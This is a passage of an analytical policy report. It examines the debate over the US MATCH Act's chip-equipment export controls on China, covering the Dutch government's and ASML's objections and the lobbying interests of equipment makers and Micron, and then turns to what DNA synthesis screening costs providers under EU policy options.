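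Jetten intends to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Amuse on X imagines a deal in which the Dutch immediately stop servicing the most capable scanners at several advanced Chinese factories, in return for continued case-by-case licensing at some older ones. Nobody has said that Jetten plans to offer these terms. Such a deal might fail the bill's test of equal practical effect even if it slowed China's advanced production sooner than a full ban would. That possibility is a stronger objection to a fixed deadline than anything in the Dutch government's own statements.

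### Would a ban speed up Chinese rivals?

Dassen's warning depends on three premises:

1. Chinese chipmakers buy from ASML when they can, so Chinese lithography makers lack the customers they need to improve.
2. A ban would send those customers to the Chinese lithography makers.
3. The extra money and experience would produce good Chinese machines sooner than they would otherwise arrive.

The first premise is weaker than it was, because the Chinese government already tells chip factories to buy half their equipment from domestic suppliers. A Chinese lithography maker will probably get customers with or without an American ban. Still, state pressure doesn't make chipmakers prefer a worse machine, and a ban would remove the better alternative.

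The second premise has some support. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Chinese toolmakers now have more than a quarter of their home market, up from less than a tenth in 2021. Governments tightened export controls over the same period, but Chinese subsidies and purchasing rules also helped domestic toolmakers, so the controls can't explain all of the growth. The gains were mostly outside lithography, where Chinese toolmakers still meet only about 1 per cent of demand.

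The EUV ban, in force since 2019, is the closest thing to a test of the third premise. Seven years later, Chinese chipmakers still make their most advanced chips by repeated exposure on DUV machines. Industry insiders estimate that about 40 per cent of the chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80, Hindustan Times reports. David Dai of Bernstein says that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. If the ban sped up Chinese research, that research has not yet produced a replacement for EUV machines. Immersion DUV is older and easier to copy, so a ban on it might not stay effective for as long.

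The bill also seems to have been written with Dassen's objection in mind. The House committee's text covers the factories of Chinese equipment makers as well as those of chipmakers. ASML's would-be rivals would gain customers but lose American and allied parts that they may need to build their machines. Whether they would progress faster or slower as a result depends on how quickly they can replace those parts.

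Suppose, though, that Dassen is right and a ban leads China to produce good immersion machines in 2030 instead of 2034, to use invented dates. Until 2030, Chinese chipmakers would have fewer machines than they would without the ban. After that, they would use Chinese machines where they might have kept using Dutch ones. This would hurt ASML, but it would hurt American or Dutch security only if there were some security advantage to China using Dutch machines rather than its own.

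There may be strategic reasons to hold off on broader controls. As long as Chinese factories depend on ASML, governments can threaten to withdraw its servicing in a crisis. IO+ estimates that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese factories would degrade within 12 to 18 months. And if broader controls led Chinese firms to master immersion DUV sooner, those firms might also reach EUV sooner. The first argument holds only if governments would eventually be willing to withdraw servicing, and Dutch ministers have given no sign of when they would.

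A servicing ban could also lead Chinese firms to learn more from the machines they already own. A lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein expects that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography firm, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. A chipmaker can take a machine apart today, but it would lose scarce working equipment. It has less to lose by handing over a machine that will fail anyway for lack of parts.

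John Moolenaar, the House China committee chairman, replies that Beijing will push ASML out anyway. That would make a ban less costly to ASML, but it would also weaken the case for one, because China would eventually escape the control by building its own machines. Both sides expect Chinese lithography makers to catch up. They disagree about how long that will take and how much the years until then are worth, and neither has offered a good estimate.

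Most of Dassen's argument concerns what Chinese firms could build, so it would stand even if ASML had no sales in China. One part does depend on those sales, which, as Hindustan Times points out, help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. If ASML lost them, its growth elsewhere should cushion its research budget for now.

### Who decides what leaves the Netherlands?

The Dutch government objects on grounds of sovereignty. It argues that each country sets its own export rules, so the United States has no right to apply its rules to Dutch machines without Dutch consent, as the MATCH Act would. Sjoerdsma recently said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", referring to the town where ASML has its headquarters.

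This objection concerns how Washington would impose the controls, and the Netherlands could raise it even if it agreed with every limit in the bill. Sjoerdsma said in June that he wanted to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands but that this had to happen "on a voluntary basis". The Dutch limits of 2023 followed an agreement with Washington, and no Dutch minister now proposes to lift them.

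Supporters answer that the bill gives allies time to write their own rules, and that the American controls would not apply if they do. That is true, but the allies would have to write rules with the effect Congress had chosen, and do so under threat, which is hard to call voluntary. A better answer is that the United States may put conditions on its own goods. If ASML builds American components into its machines, the United States can refuse to supply them for machines that go to China, just as the Dutch government can refuse to license the finished machine. This argument is much weaker for a Dutch machine that falls under American law only because some of its chips came from factories that use American tools.

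Persuasion and compulsion have also been harder to tell apart in practice than the Dutch now suggest. The Netherlands let the first EUV licence lapse in 2019 after American pressure, and until 2024 the United States also licensed two Dutch-made immersion models by name. IO+ reports that Dutch critics accuse the government of yielding to Washington for years, even though ASML is Europe's best source of geopolitical leverage. Dutch ministers may now defend the principle so firmly partly because they compromised on it before.

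Šefčovič also claimed that European controls already work and that nothing leaks through them. This doesn't answer the bill's sponsors, who mainly object to legal sales.

The sovereignty argument would be just as sound if ASML sold nothing to China, but it would probably get much less attention. Germany, home to two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, supported the Dutch at the November meeting. Zeiss warned that the American measures would disproportionately burden European high-tech companies. But Portugal and Ireland, whose commercial stake is harder to identify, also expressed support, which suggests that some governments object to the principle, or at least to the precedent.

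### Retaliation, and what Chinese law would do to ASML

Opponents also warn that China would retaliate, perhaps by further limiting exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States. This counts against the bill only if China can retaliate, would do so, and would cause more damage than the ban would prevent.

The first two premises are easy to accept. Beijing has called the bill "technological terrorism", TV3 reports. It also used raw materials as a bargaining tool last year. China suspended new controls on rare earths in return for Trump's one-year suspension of a rule that would have extended American controls to affiliates of listed Chinese companies, according to Amuse on X. The third premise is harder to judge. Nobody has published a good estimate of the damage, and a government that backed down whenever China threatened to retaliate would have no effective controls.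 The harm from retaliation is something to weigh against the benefit of a ban. Europeans could reasonably add that they would suffer much of that harm because of a law they had no vote on.

A ban would affect other industries even if China didn't retaliate. Chinese factories make about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type used in cars and consumer electronics. Hindustan Times argues that without new DUV machines, China could not expand this production and supplies would tighten. Exempting equipment for older chips would avoid much of this, though the same machines can help to make advanced ones.

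ASML faces legal risks in China. According to IO+, China adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. IO+ also lists China's Blocking Rules, which are meant to counter the reach of other countries' laws inside China, as a legal risk to ASML.

ASML has contracts to service machines at Chinese factories. If the MATCH Act passed and the Netherlands did not adopt matching controls, Washington could order ASML to stop that servicing. ASML would then break American law if it continued, and risk a Chinese penalty if it stopped. The House committee's text would also have US officials write to the chief executives of affected companies, describing their duties and the penalties for violating them. Chinese authorities could use the date of that letter to show when ASML began to put American orders above its contracts.

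The United States can punish ASML more than China can, because it can cut off components and software that ASML needs for machines it sells everywhere. China can fine ASML, and perhaps seize its assets or restrict its staff in China, but it can't easily do without ASML while so few Chinese lithography machines are available. If ASML had to choose, it would almost certainly obey Washington, although Chinese penalties could make that expensive.

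The decrees matter most for commitments ASML has already made, such as long service agreements and accepted orders, because declining a new contract does not breach an existing one. Techzine notes that ending maintenance would in effect force ASML into breach of contract. Congress could reduce the problem by giving existing contracts time to run out, but this would let Chinese factories keep their machines working in the meantime. The House committee's slightly milder rule on servicing would help only if officials made exceptions to its presumption of denial.

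The decrees may affect what ASML says as well as what it does. If ASML ever had to explain to a Chinese court why it stopped servicing a factory, it would want to be able to say that it had no choice, and open support for the MATCH Act would undermine that defence. This is speculation about motive, but the legal risk would give even a company that didn't mind the ban a reason to keep quiet or oppose it.

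These decrees threaten ASML only because it has contracts in China. The wider warning about raw materials would apply even if ASML had never sold a machine there, because Chinese retaliation would hurt carmakers and electronics firms.

### The exemption for Nvidia

Critics in Europe accuse Washington of applying its security argument selectively. The Trump administration let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, IO+ reports. It seems inconsistent to allow those sales while treating an older Dutch machine as a threat. Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, a Dutch and a German member of the European Parliament, have warned that such selective enforcement could erode Europe's trust in the United States.

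The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't defeat the case for broader controls, because Washington could become consistent by stopping Nvidia's sales as well as ASML's. Many in Congress want to move in that direction, and the measures competing for space in the defence bill include more congressional oversight of chip exports and location trackers on some chips. The complaint is also partly about a disagreement between two branches of the American government, since the exemption came from the White House and the MATCH Act comes from Congress.

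A government could consistently allow chip sales to China while forbidding sales of the machines that make chips. A chip adds a fixed amount of computing power and then ages, while an immersion machine can help make new chips for many years. Selling chips may also keep Chinese customers from switching to Huawei. But taking a share of the chip revenue makes it harder to believe that the government based its decision on security.

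The comparison with Nvidia also leaves out American equipment makers, ASML's nearest American counterparts, which already face tighter rules in China than ASML does. The bill's sponsors present it as a way to end that disadvantage. Moolenaar's investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers increased their equipment sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, according to Amuse on X. Because that total includes American firms, it doesn't show that foreign firms took the business the Americans had to refuse.

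The rule would be unfair even if ASML sold nothing in China, because the unfairness depends only on how Washington treats American companies. But ASML would then have no reason to complain, since the rule would cost it nothing.

### Does dependence on China explain the opposition?

The Dutch government's opposition grew in 2026 as ASML's dependence on Chinese sales fell, whereas one might expect it to have softened if that dependence were the cause. China accounted for 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the government went from refusing to comment to trying to defeat the bill. Sjoerdsma made his June visit at the end of a quarter in which China bought only 14 per cent of ASML's machines by value, its lowest share in more than a year.

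However, China's share of ASML's sales fell largely because sales to other countries grew, so it is a poor measure of what ASML stands to lose. A company that plans factories and suppliers years ahead will also care more about future sales to China than about one spring of weak sales there.

The chance of a ban also rose. The expected loss is roughly the probability of a ban multiplied by the sales ASML would lose. Suppose, for illustration, that ASML had €9 billion a year at risk in April and a 10 per cent chance of losing it, for an expected loss of €0.9 billion. If the sum at risk then fell to €6 billion but the chance rose to 50 per cent, the expected loss would be €3 billion. Opposition can therefore grow while dependence falls. The timing of the Dutch response fits this explanation. The Dutch went to Washington after the House committee had approved the bill, and they became more outspoken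 in November as sponsors pushed to include it in the defence bill.

ASML's conduct changed less than the government's. The company was lobbying by mid-April and made its main public argument in October, before the Dutch rejection. It was ministers who escalated, and they had to consider the precedent, their critics at home and ASML, Europe's most valuable company. Nicole Maes, a Dutch member of parliament, linked the company's interests to the country's when she called the bill "disastrous for ASML, and therefore also for the Dutch economy".

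Dependence probably explains why the Netherlands has fought this bill so much harder than most of its neighbours. It is less useful for predicting how opposition changes from month to month, and it may not explain differences between companies well either. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron earn an even larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times, so they would have at least as much reason to resist if dependence were all that mattered.

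## Why do some equipment makers want their rivals bound by the same rules?

An equipment maker may oppose a control because it loses sales or because its competitors keep theirs. Only lifting the control would fully resolve the first complaint, but extending it to the competitors would resolve the second.

The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have reason to make both complaints. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted their sales and service to advanced Chinese factories, while foreign competitors have kept more freedom to sell and service similar machines. The MATCH Act would put the foreign firms under matching limits. Its sponsors say this would be fairer to American companies, though that doesn't mean the companies want the bill.

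### How the American firms came under tighter rules

In October 2022, the US government barred exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment to make them. It updated the rules in October 2023 and extended them in December 2024 to more equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors need, according to The Next Web.

The limits on support by American citizens and residents cover even machines already in advanced Chinese factories. An American company also counts as a US person, so it can't avoid the restriction by sending a foreign engineer.

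Dutch and Japanese firms face looser controls than their American rivals. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that Applied, Lam and KLA may not service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still may, even where they can no longer sell a new machine of the same kind. The American government had expected its allies to match its rules. Japan introduced export licences nine months after the American rules and the Netherlands tightened its own after eleven, but four years on neither has matched the American limits on servicing.

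A supplier that can't service its machines will also find it harder to sell new ones. For example, a Chinese chipmaker might be choosing between an American etching machine and a Japanese one for an older factory that both firms may lawfully supply. If it expects American rules to spread to that factory, it has good reason to buy the Japanese machine, because the Japanese firm's engineers could keep servicing it.

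ChinaTalk says that servicing in China can provide up to 25 per cent of an allied company's income. That is far too high for ASML, which earned a little over 4 per cent of its 2025 sales from servicing in China and roughly a quarter from servicing and upgrades worldwide. Tokyo Electron's servicing and parts business brought in ¥626 billion in the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce. If China accounted for 34.1 per cent of that business, as it did of the company's total revenue, servicing and parts there would have brought in about ¥213 billion.

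In February 2025 Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said the December 2024 rules would cost the company about $400 million in sales that fiscal year, or 1.4 per cent of the revenue analysts expected, by SiliconANGLE's (2025) calculation. That excludes any sales already lost under the earlier rules. By August Applied had a large backlog of pending licence applications and assumed that none would be approved in the next quarter, according to Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). In November it forecast that spending on chipmaking equipment in China would fall in 2026 as tighter American controls limited its access to the market, according to TrendForce's *Applied Materials Flags a 2026 China Fab Spending Drop* (2025).

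None of these figures shows who got the sales that Applied lost. Some may have gone to Tokyo Electron and some to Chinese toolmakers, and some factories may have bought less. Applied also blamed its weak August forecast on Chinese chipmakers pausing to absorb equipment they had already bought. China still provides a larger share of Applied's revenue than of ASML's, so Chinese customers have not abandoned American suppliers.

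### Two equipment makers and one buyer

An example with invented numbers shows why a company might want its rival restricted and still prefer no restrictions at all. An American and a Japanese firm make equivalent etching machines, and each earns $10 million in profit per machine. A Chinese chipmaker wants 20 machines, ten for an advanced factory and ten for an older one. With no controls, the chipmaker buys ten from each firm.

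Now Washington bars the American firm from supplying the advanced factory, so the Japanese firm sells all ten machines there. The American firm may still supply the older factory, but the buyer worries about losing support later, so it orders only two American machines and eight Japanese ones.

If the same control covers both firms, neither can supply the advanced factory. The buyer no longer has a reason to favour the Japanese firm, so it splits the older factory's order evenly. The last row of the table shows a wider control that covers every factory the buyer owns.

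| Control | American firm's profit | Japanese firm's profit | Machines the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | 20 |
| Advanced factory, American firm only | $20 million | $180 million | 20 |
| Advanced factory, both firms | $50 million | $50 million | 10 |
| All the buyer's factories, both firms | $0 | $0 | 0 |

The American firm does best with no control. If there has to be one, the firm prefers that it also bind its Japanese rival, because that leaves it with $50 million instead of $20 million. The Japanese firm does best when the control binds only the American firm.

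The American firm's $30 million gain from the shared control comes entirely from sales to the older factory, not the advanced one. If the buyer had always split the older factory's order evenly, the American firm would earn $50 million whether or not the control covered its rival. It might still want the rival covered, because the rival's profits from China can pay for research that helps it win customers elsewhere.

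In this example, the uneven control fails from the government's point of view, because the buyer still gets all 20 machines. Real machines are less interchangeable, and suppliers can't always fill a competitor's orders, so an uneven control can still slow a factory down. But the government and the American firm both have reason to prefer a shared control to an uneven one, even though they disagree about whether to have a control at all.

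Extending the control to the Japanese firm would cost it $130 million, more than four times what the American firm would gain. The Japanese firm would therefore lobby harder, which may help to explain why ASML, rather than an American competitor, has been the most vocal company on the MATCH Act. An American toolmaker also wants to keep its Chinese customers, and would be reluctant to tell them that it had campaigned to cut off their other suppliers.

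A demand for equal treatment can also delay a control. If an American firm persuades Washington to wait until Japan agrees to the same rule, and Japan never does, no control takes effect, which is the outcome the firm wanted most. So the effect of a company's request for a level playing field depends heavily on whether it accepts restrictions on itself in the meantime.

The example leaves out Chinese equipment makers. Under a shared control, they could supply the advanced factory and use the money and experience to compete for the older one. If they took more than six of the older factory's ten machines, and the American and Japanese firms split the rest, the American firm would sell fewer than two and be worse off than when it alone faced the control. This is a bigger danger for suppliers of etching and deposition machines, such as Applied and Lam, than for ASML. ChinaTalk judges Chinese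 etching and deposition machines to be at or near the standard needed for advanced chips, though perhaps slower and in short supply.

### What the equipment makers want from the MATCH Act

The American firms Applied, Lam and KLA have long argued that looser Dutch and Japanese rules let Chinese customers switch to foreign suppliers, according to TrendForce. The news service's paraphrase doesn't make clear whether the firms would rather see allied rules tightened or American ones relaxed. Applied's licence applications show that it, at least, still wanted to make some of the restricted sales.

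All three companies and Tokyo Electron have lobbied on the MATCH Act. In April, TrendForce relayed a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that they were lobbying "from a different perspective" from that of Micron, the American memory-chip maker that backs the bill. TrendForce describes this as equipment makers pushing back on the effects of export controls. This is evidence that they wanted to change the bill, but not necessarily to defeat it. The account is also secondhand and groups together four companies with different interests.

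Equipment makers have already won one change. The original bill would have banned sales of cryogenic etching machines, which etch chips at very low temperatures, anywhere in China. TrendForce says that suppliers objected and that a later version dropped the nationwide ban. TrendForce doesn't name the suppliers, but analysts had considered Tokyo Electron one of the firms most at risk.

Tokyo Electron has more to lose from the bill than the American firms do, because it would lose freedoms that they have already lost. Its position is closer to ASML's, and the payoff example suggests that it should prefer the present rules to any version of the bill. Strong demand elsewhere would soften the loss. According to TrendForce, Japan's equipment industry association forecast in July that sales of Japanese-made chipmaking equipment would rise 26 per cent in fiscal 2026 and another 13 per cent in 2027.

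The American firms' interests are more mixed. The bill would bring allied rules closer to the American ones, which they should like, but it would also extend the limits on what they themselves may sell and service. TrendForce notes that under the existing rules, a Chinese company could buy a machine for an older factory that was not on the restricted list and then move it within the group. The bill would cover factories, owners and affiliates together, which would make the restrictions harder to evade but also take away lawful sales to older factories. The last row of the payoff table shows the effect. An American firm that would gain $30 million from a shared control on the advanced factory would lose $20 million, its whole remaining business with this buyer, if the control covered everything the buyer owned.

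TrendForce similarly expects American suppliers to compete under more consistent conditions but not to return to growth in China, and says the additional limits would still reduce their revenue from equipment and servicing. An American toolmaker would therefore have good reason to support matching allied rules while lobbying to narrow the list of factories. It is not known whether Applied, Lam or KLA asked for exactly that.

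The bill would also make the American controls harder to relax, because it would put them in a statute that an administration could not change alone. At present, any administration can loosen them without Congress, as Tom's Hardware (2026) points out. ChinaTalk notes that the Trump administration has considered loosening some of them.

A firm that expects the rules to loosen may therefore prefer to wait. In the example, if p is the chance that Washington soon drops its control on the American firm, waiting gives that firm an expected profit of 20 + 80p million dollars, compared with a certain 50 million under a shared control. Waiting is better if p is above 37.5 per cent. That threshold depends entirely on the invented profits, but a company that objects strongly to uneven rules can still have a sound commercial reason not to want equal ones fixed in law.

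SEMI, the trade body for the chip industry's suppliers, has members on both sides of this dispute. Its lobbying report for April to June, SEMI (2026), lists the MATCH Act alongside ten other trade bills without stating a position on any of them. SEMI spent $470,000 on lobbying that quarter, but this also covered taxes, chemicals, immigration and other issues. The people it sent to discuss trade included a former employee of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, and a former counsel to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the MATCH Act.

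SEMI would have trouble pleasing all its members. In the example, the uneven control leaves the two firms' combined profit at $200 million, while the shared control cuts it to $100 million. A body representing both firms would have reason to resist the shared control, even though one of them gains from it. Members can more easily agree on faster licensing. SEMI also lobbied on licensing policy, on how the bureau consults industry, and on a bill about licensing efficiency.

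### Who says the bill is fair to American firms?

The bill's sponsors make the fairness argument more openly than the equipment makers do. The text the House committee took up (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gives "a level global playing field" as one reason for working with allies. Representative Mike Lawler used nearly the same phrase in a statement from Rep. Baumgartner's office, and the Senate sponsors say in a release from Senate Democrats that the bill levels the playing field for American firms. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group backing the bill, agrees.

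Senator Andy Kim, one of the bill's sponsors, described it as levelling "the competitive landscape", according to Manufacturing Dive. Statements like this show how the sponsors want to promote the bill, but they are weak evidence of what American toolmakers asked for, because politicians may invoke fairness to a company that would rather have its sales back. Manufacturing Dive also reports that the Commerce Department recently fined Applied over sales to China.

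Washington could also make the rules more equal by relaxing its own. Analysts at CSIS lean this way, arguing that the United States should sell China more critical technology because Chinese dependence gives Washington leverage, and that reducing exports gives up that leverage. American toolmakers would presumably welcome the sales, but relaxing the rules would mean giving up much of the control.

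### Micron and the price of memory

Micron stands to gain from tighter equipment controls without losing any equipment sales, because it makes memory chips and competes with two Chinese companies named in the bill, CXMT and YMTC. In April, Reuters reported that Micron had been a driving force behind the bill, according to Trivium China's *Micron backs US bill targeting China memory rivals* (2026).

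Lobbying records are consistent with that report, but they can't confirm it. Micron's outside lobbying firm, Hill East Group (2026), reported $30,000 in income from Micron for April to June. It listed five lobbyists and named only one bill, the MATCH Act. Micron (2026) reported $670,000 in lobbying expenses for the same quarter, which should include its payments to outside firms. Its own lobbyists contacted the White House and the Commerce Department as well as Congress. Micron's filing refers only to advanced manufacturing and American competitiveness, so we can't tell how much of the money was spent on the bill. Neither filing shows which side Micron took.

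Some of the bill's sponsors have openly said they want to help the American chip industry. Senator Jim Risch of Idaho, where Micron is based, said the bill would stop adversaries from undermining the industry. Representative John Mannion spoke of the United States leading the next generation of memory-chip manufacturing. Politicians can be expected to consider the interests of a large employer, so these remarks don't show that Micron wrote their policy.

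Micron would benefit if its Chinese competitors could not expand. Memory prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of AI data centres. CSIS says that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, and that disruption to either would push prices up further. A 5 per cent price rise would bring a company selling $10 billion of memory a quarter an extra $500 million at almost no extra cost. Micron might also get new lithography machines sooner, since they are scarce and Chinese memory makers are competing for them.

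Companies that buy memory have the opposite interest. Apple wants to use CXMT's chips in devices it sells outside the United States, and Micron opposes this. *Apple, Micron's clash over CXMT puts White House in the middle* (Hess, 2026) reports that both companies are lobbying the administration, which may have to choose between cheaper products and more domestic chip production. The MATCH Act would not stop Apple from buying CXMT's chips, but it could leave CXMT with fewer to sell. Hindustan Times notes that the industry is counting on new Chinese supply to lower the price of older memory chips.

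The change to the cryogenic etching rule suited both the equipment makers and Micron. The equipment makers avoided a China-wide ban, while Micron's rivals CXMT and YMTC stayed on the list of companies facing wider restrictions. There is no evidence that anyone negotiated this as a bargain, but it shows how a bill can become less costly to equipment makers and still keep a chipmaker's support.

The security argument for holding back Micron's Chinese competitors is strongest for high-bandwidth memory, because AI processors depend on it. Micron would also profit from limits on ordinary memory for phones and laptops, where the security risk is much less obvious. The bill restricts CXMT as a company, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. This is partly justified, since high-bandwidth memory is built from DRAM, which CXMT makes. That justification is weaker for YMTC, which mainly makes NAND,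 the slower memory used for storage.

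## What does screening cost a DNA synthesis provider?

Screening probably costs a DNA synthesis provider a few dollars on an average order, though estimates vary widely. Most of that pays for people to check customers and look into flagged orders. A provider gets very little in return, because nearly all the benefit of preventing a pandemic goes to other people.

### Software, staff and lost sales

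Screening software was once a serious expense. In *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019), Diggans and Leproust, who both worked for the large American provider Twist Bioscience, wrote that the programs that compare orders with known pathogens needed a lot of computing power and were prone to false alarms. They said a company generally needed someone with a PhD in bioinformatics to set up a screening system and interpret its results daily.

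Free tools such as SecureDNA and the Common Mechanism (from the biosecurity organisation IBBIS) have since removed much of the software cost. The Washington think tank IFP says in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that free tools can check thousands of bases a second, so an 1,800-base gene would take about a second. IFP says that no provider can now credibly claim sequence screening is too expensive.

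Providers still have to pay the people who use these tools. Three European providers interviewed for RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) said the main costs were training, labour and customer checks. In RAND's cost model, the ten inputs that most affect the estimate for mandatory screening include the chance of a flag, the minutes staff spend checking a customer, and staff wages, but not the price of software.

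To check a customer, staff look through publications, institutional affiliations and sanctions lists. IFP cites a recent study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and found the AI-assisted checks at least as accurate. RAND reports that some companies pay about $20 per check. A provider that checks each customer once a year can spread the cost over repeat orders, so a $14.04 check comes to $1.40 per order if the customer places ten orders that year and the full $14.04 if they place only one.

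Providers must also review the orders that screening flags. People responsible for compliance and legal risk at screening companies told RAND that, under new rules, they expected screening to flag between 0.5 and 4 per cent of orders and reviewers to release 95 to 99 per cent of those. RAND assumes that checking the customer's legitimacy costs €100 per flagged order, or €0.50 to €4 per order when spread over all orders. It calls the €100 figure conservative and expects better tools to reduce the cost.

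Broader rules could raise the flag rate. In 2023 the US health department widened its definition of a sequence of concern and strengthened its screening recommendations, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025).

Refused sales cost providers very little. RAND puts current rejections below 0.001 per cent of orders, or one in 100,000. It expects providers to become more cautious once they face legal risk, and to wrongly reject between 0.01 and 0.11 per cent of orders, or at most about one in 900. Providers could lose more from orders that customers never place. RAND expects mandatory screening to reduce orders in the EU by 0.6 per cent, as some researchers give up projects, move abroad or decide that the paperwork isn't worth it.

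The cost of delays is harder to estimate. Most orders pass automated screening without delay, but a manual review can hold up an urgent or unusual order. Some of RAND's interviewees worried that customers would turn to illegal suppliers or buy their own benchtop synthesisers, while others had noticed no harm to their business. RAND counts delay as a loss to research, and its figure for providers covers only what they spend on screening.

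RAND does not give a separate cost for keeping records. Under the mandatory system it describes, providers would keep records for a minimum period, perhaps five years, and report suspicious orders to a national contact point. Storing the text of an order costs almost nothing. The larger expense is probably the time staff, managers and lawyers spend showing inspectors that the company complies.

RAND estimates that a legal mandate would create indirect costs of this kind equal to one to three times the direct costs. If so, including them would raise the cost of following up flagged orders from €0.50 to €4 to a total of €1 to €16. RAND derived the multiple from Canadian research on how regulation affects firms' productivity, so it may not fit DNA synthesis well.

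Providers may also overspend because they don't know how much screening is enough. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) treat this uncertainty as the main problem and report that nearly all the providers and scientists they interviewed called it the biggest cost of screening. They favour a mandate, which they say would settle the question, so they have a reason to stress the uncertainty. But Diggans and Leproust also wrote in 2019 that it was hard to tell when a company's own screening system was good enough.

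### Cheaper DNA, same checks

Diggans and Leproust argue that screening becomes a larger part of the price as DNA gets cheaper. If a provider charges b per base for a gene of L bases, and screening adds s to the cost of the order, passing that cost on raises the price by the fraction s/(bL). Better manufacturing lowers b but doesn't make a customer's credentials quicker to check, so s stays roughly the same and the fraction doubles when b halves.

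DNA has already become far cheaper. IFP says making a synthetic poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002, and the genetic material for it would now cost less than $1,000.

The table shows the effect on an 1,800-base gene, and all its figures are assumptions for illustration. The first two rows use a price of 7 to 9 cents a base, and the last two halve that price. The screening costs of $2 and $10 fall within the range that RAND's figures imply.

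| Price per base | Price of the gene | Increase from $2 of screening | Increase from $10 of screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cents | $162 | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| 7 cents | $126 | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| 4.5 cents | $81 | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| 3.5 cents | $63 | 3.2% | 15.9% |

At $2 an order, few customers would notice the cost even after the price of DNA had halved. At $10, many probably would.

Screening adds a much larger share to the price of short orders. At 7 cents a base, a 100-base piece costs $7, so screening that costs $2 adds 29 per cent, and screening that costs $10 more than doubles the price. The 2010 US guidance covered only sequences of at least 200 bases, but RAND's study covers everything above 50, in line with current American and industry guidelines. The lower threshold therefore includes the products for which screening is hardest to afford.

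Providers can reduce this burden by screening short pieces together. Diggans and Leproust suggest using software to work out which longer sequences a customer could assemble from an order, and then screening those. This should produce fewer false alarms than checking each piece separately, and would also catch dangerous genes ordered in parts.

The weak point in the 2019 argument is its assumption that screening costs stay fixed. The study IFP cites suggests that AI can make a customer check nearly twelve times cheaper. For a new customer's first order of a $126 gene, the check would fall from 11 per cent of the price to 0.9 per cent. If the price of DNA then halved, that share would rise only to 1.9 per cent. The argument still applies to work that needs a person, and Diggans and Leproust point out that false alarms limit how far labour costs can fall. They gave no dollar figures, and they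 were also arguing for public funding of better screening tools, from which Twist would benefit.

### What RAND estimated for the European Union

RAND's March 2026 study, commissioned by the philanthropic donor Sentinel Bio, compares three ways for the EU to increase screening. Under the voluntary option, the European Commission would issue a non-binding code of conduct. The conditional option would require researchers with EU funding to buy from providers that screen. The mandatory option would place legal duties on all providers and on the researchers who buy from them, as the Commission proposed in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025.

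RAND's headline net benefits are €193 million a year for the voluntary option, €1.1 billion for the conditional one and €4.6 billion for the mandatory one. RAND describes these as ten-year averages, but in its detailed results they are the values for 2036, the final year, when the market would be largest. The actual ten-year averages are about a quarter to a third lower. The table gives these lower figures in millions of euros a year, measured against current practice.

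| | Voluntary | Conditional | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to EU and national authorities | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Cost to researchers of complying | 17 | 34 | 69 |
| Cost to synthesis providers | 8 | 37 | 270 |
| Research lost, delayed or moved abroad | 1 | 51 | 310 |
| Total cost | 38 | 140 | 660 |
| Harm avoided | 180 | 920 | 4,100 |
| Net benefit | 140 | 780 | 3,500 |

Mandatory screening avoids about €6 of harm for every €1 it costs. The conditional option avoids about €7 per €1 but covers much less of the market. Moving from conditional to mandatory screening would cost another €520 million a year and avoid a further €3.2 billion of harm, or about €6 for each extra €1.

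Providers would pay about 40 per cent of the cost of mandatory screening, at least initially. RAND makes no assumption about how much of this they would pass on to customers. If customers ended up paying all the private costs, including the cost of their own paperwork, RAND expects the total cost of ordering DNA to rise by about 20 per cent. Synthetic DNA usually makes up less than 1 per cent of a research budget, so this would add at most 0.2 per cent to the budget.

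Both percentages fairly describe the same cost. A government deciding whether screening would damage research should look at the 0.2 per cent, but a provider competing for an order has to worry about the 20 per cent, because customers compare its quote with those of other providers.

Almost all the estimated benefit comes from preventing pandemics. RAND assumes a 1 per cent chance in 2027 that human activity causes an outbreak on the scale of COVID-19, and raises that chance in later years as the synthesis market grows. It bases this on a survey in which experts put the annual risk at 1.5 per cent. It estimates that such a pandemic would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion, including the value of lost life and health. At €20 trillion, a 1 per cent chance is an expected loss of €200 billion a year. Mandatory screening would avoid €2.9 billion of harm in 2027, about 1.5 per cent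 of that loss.

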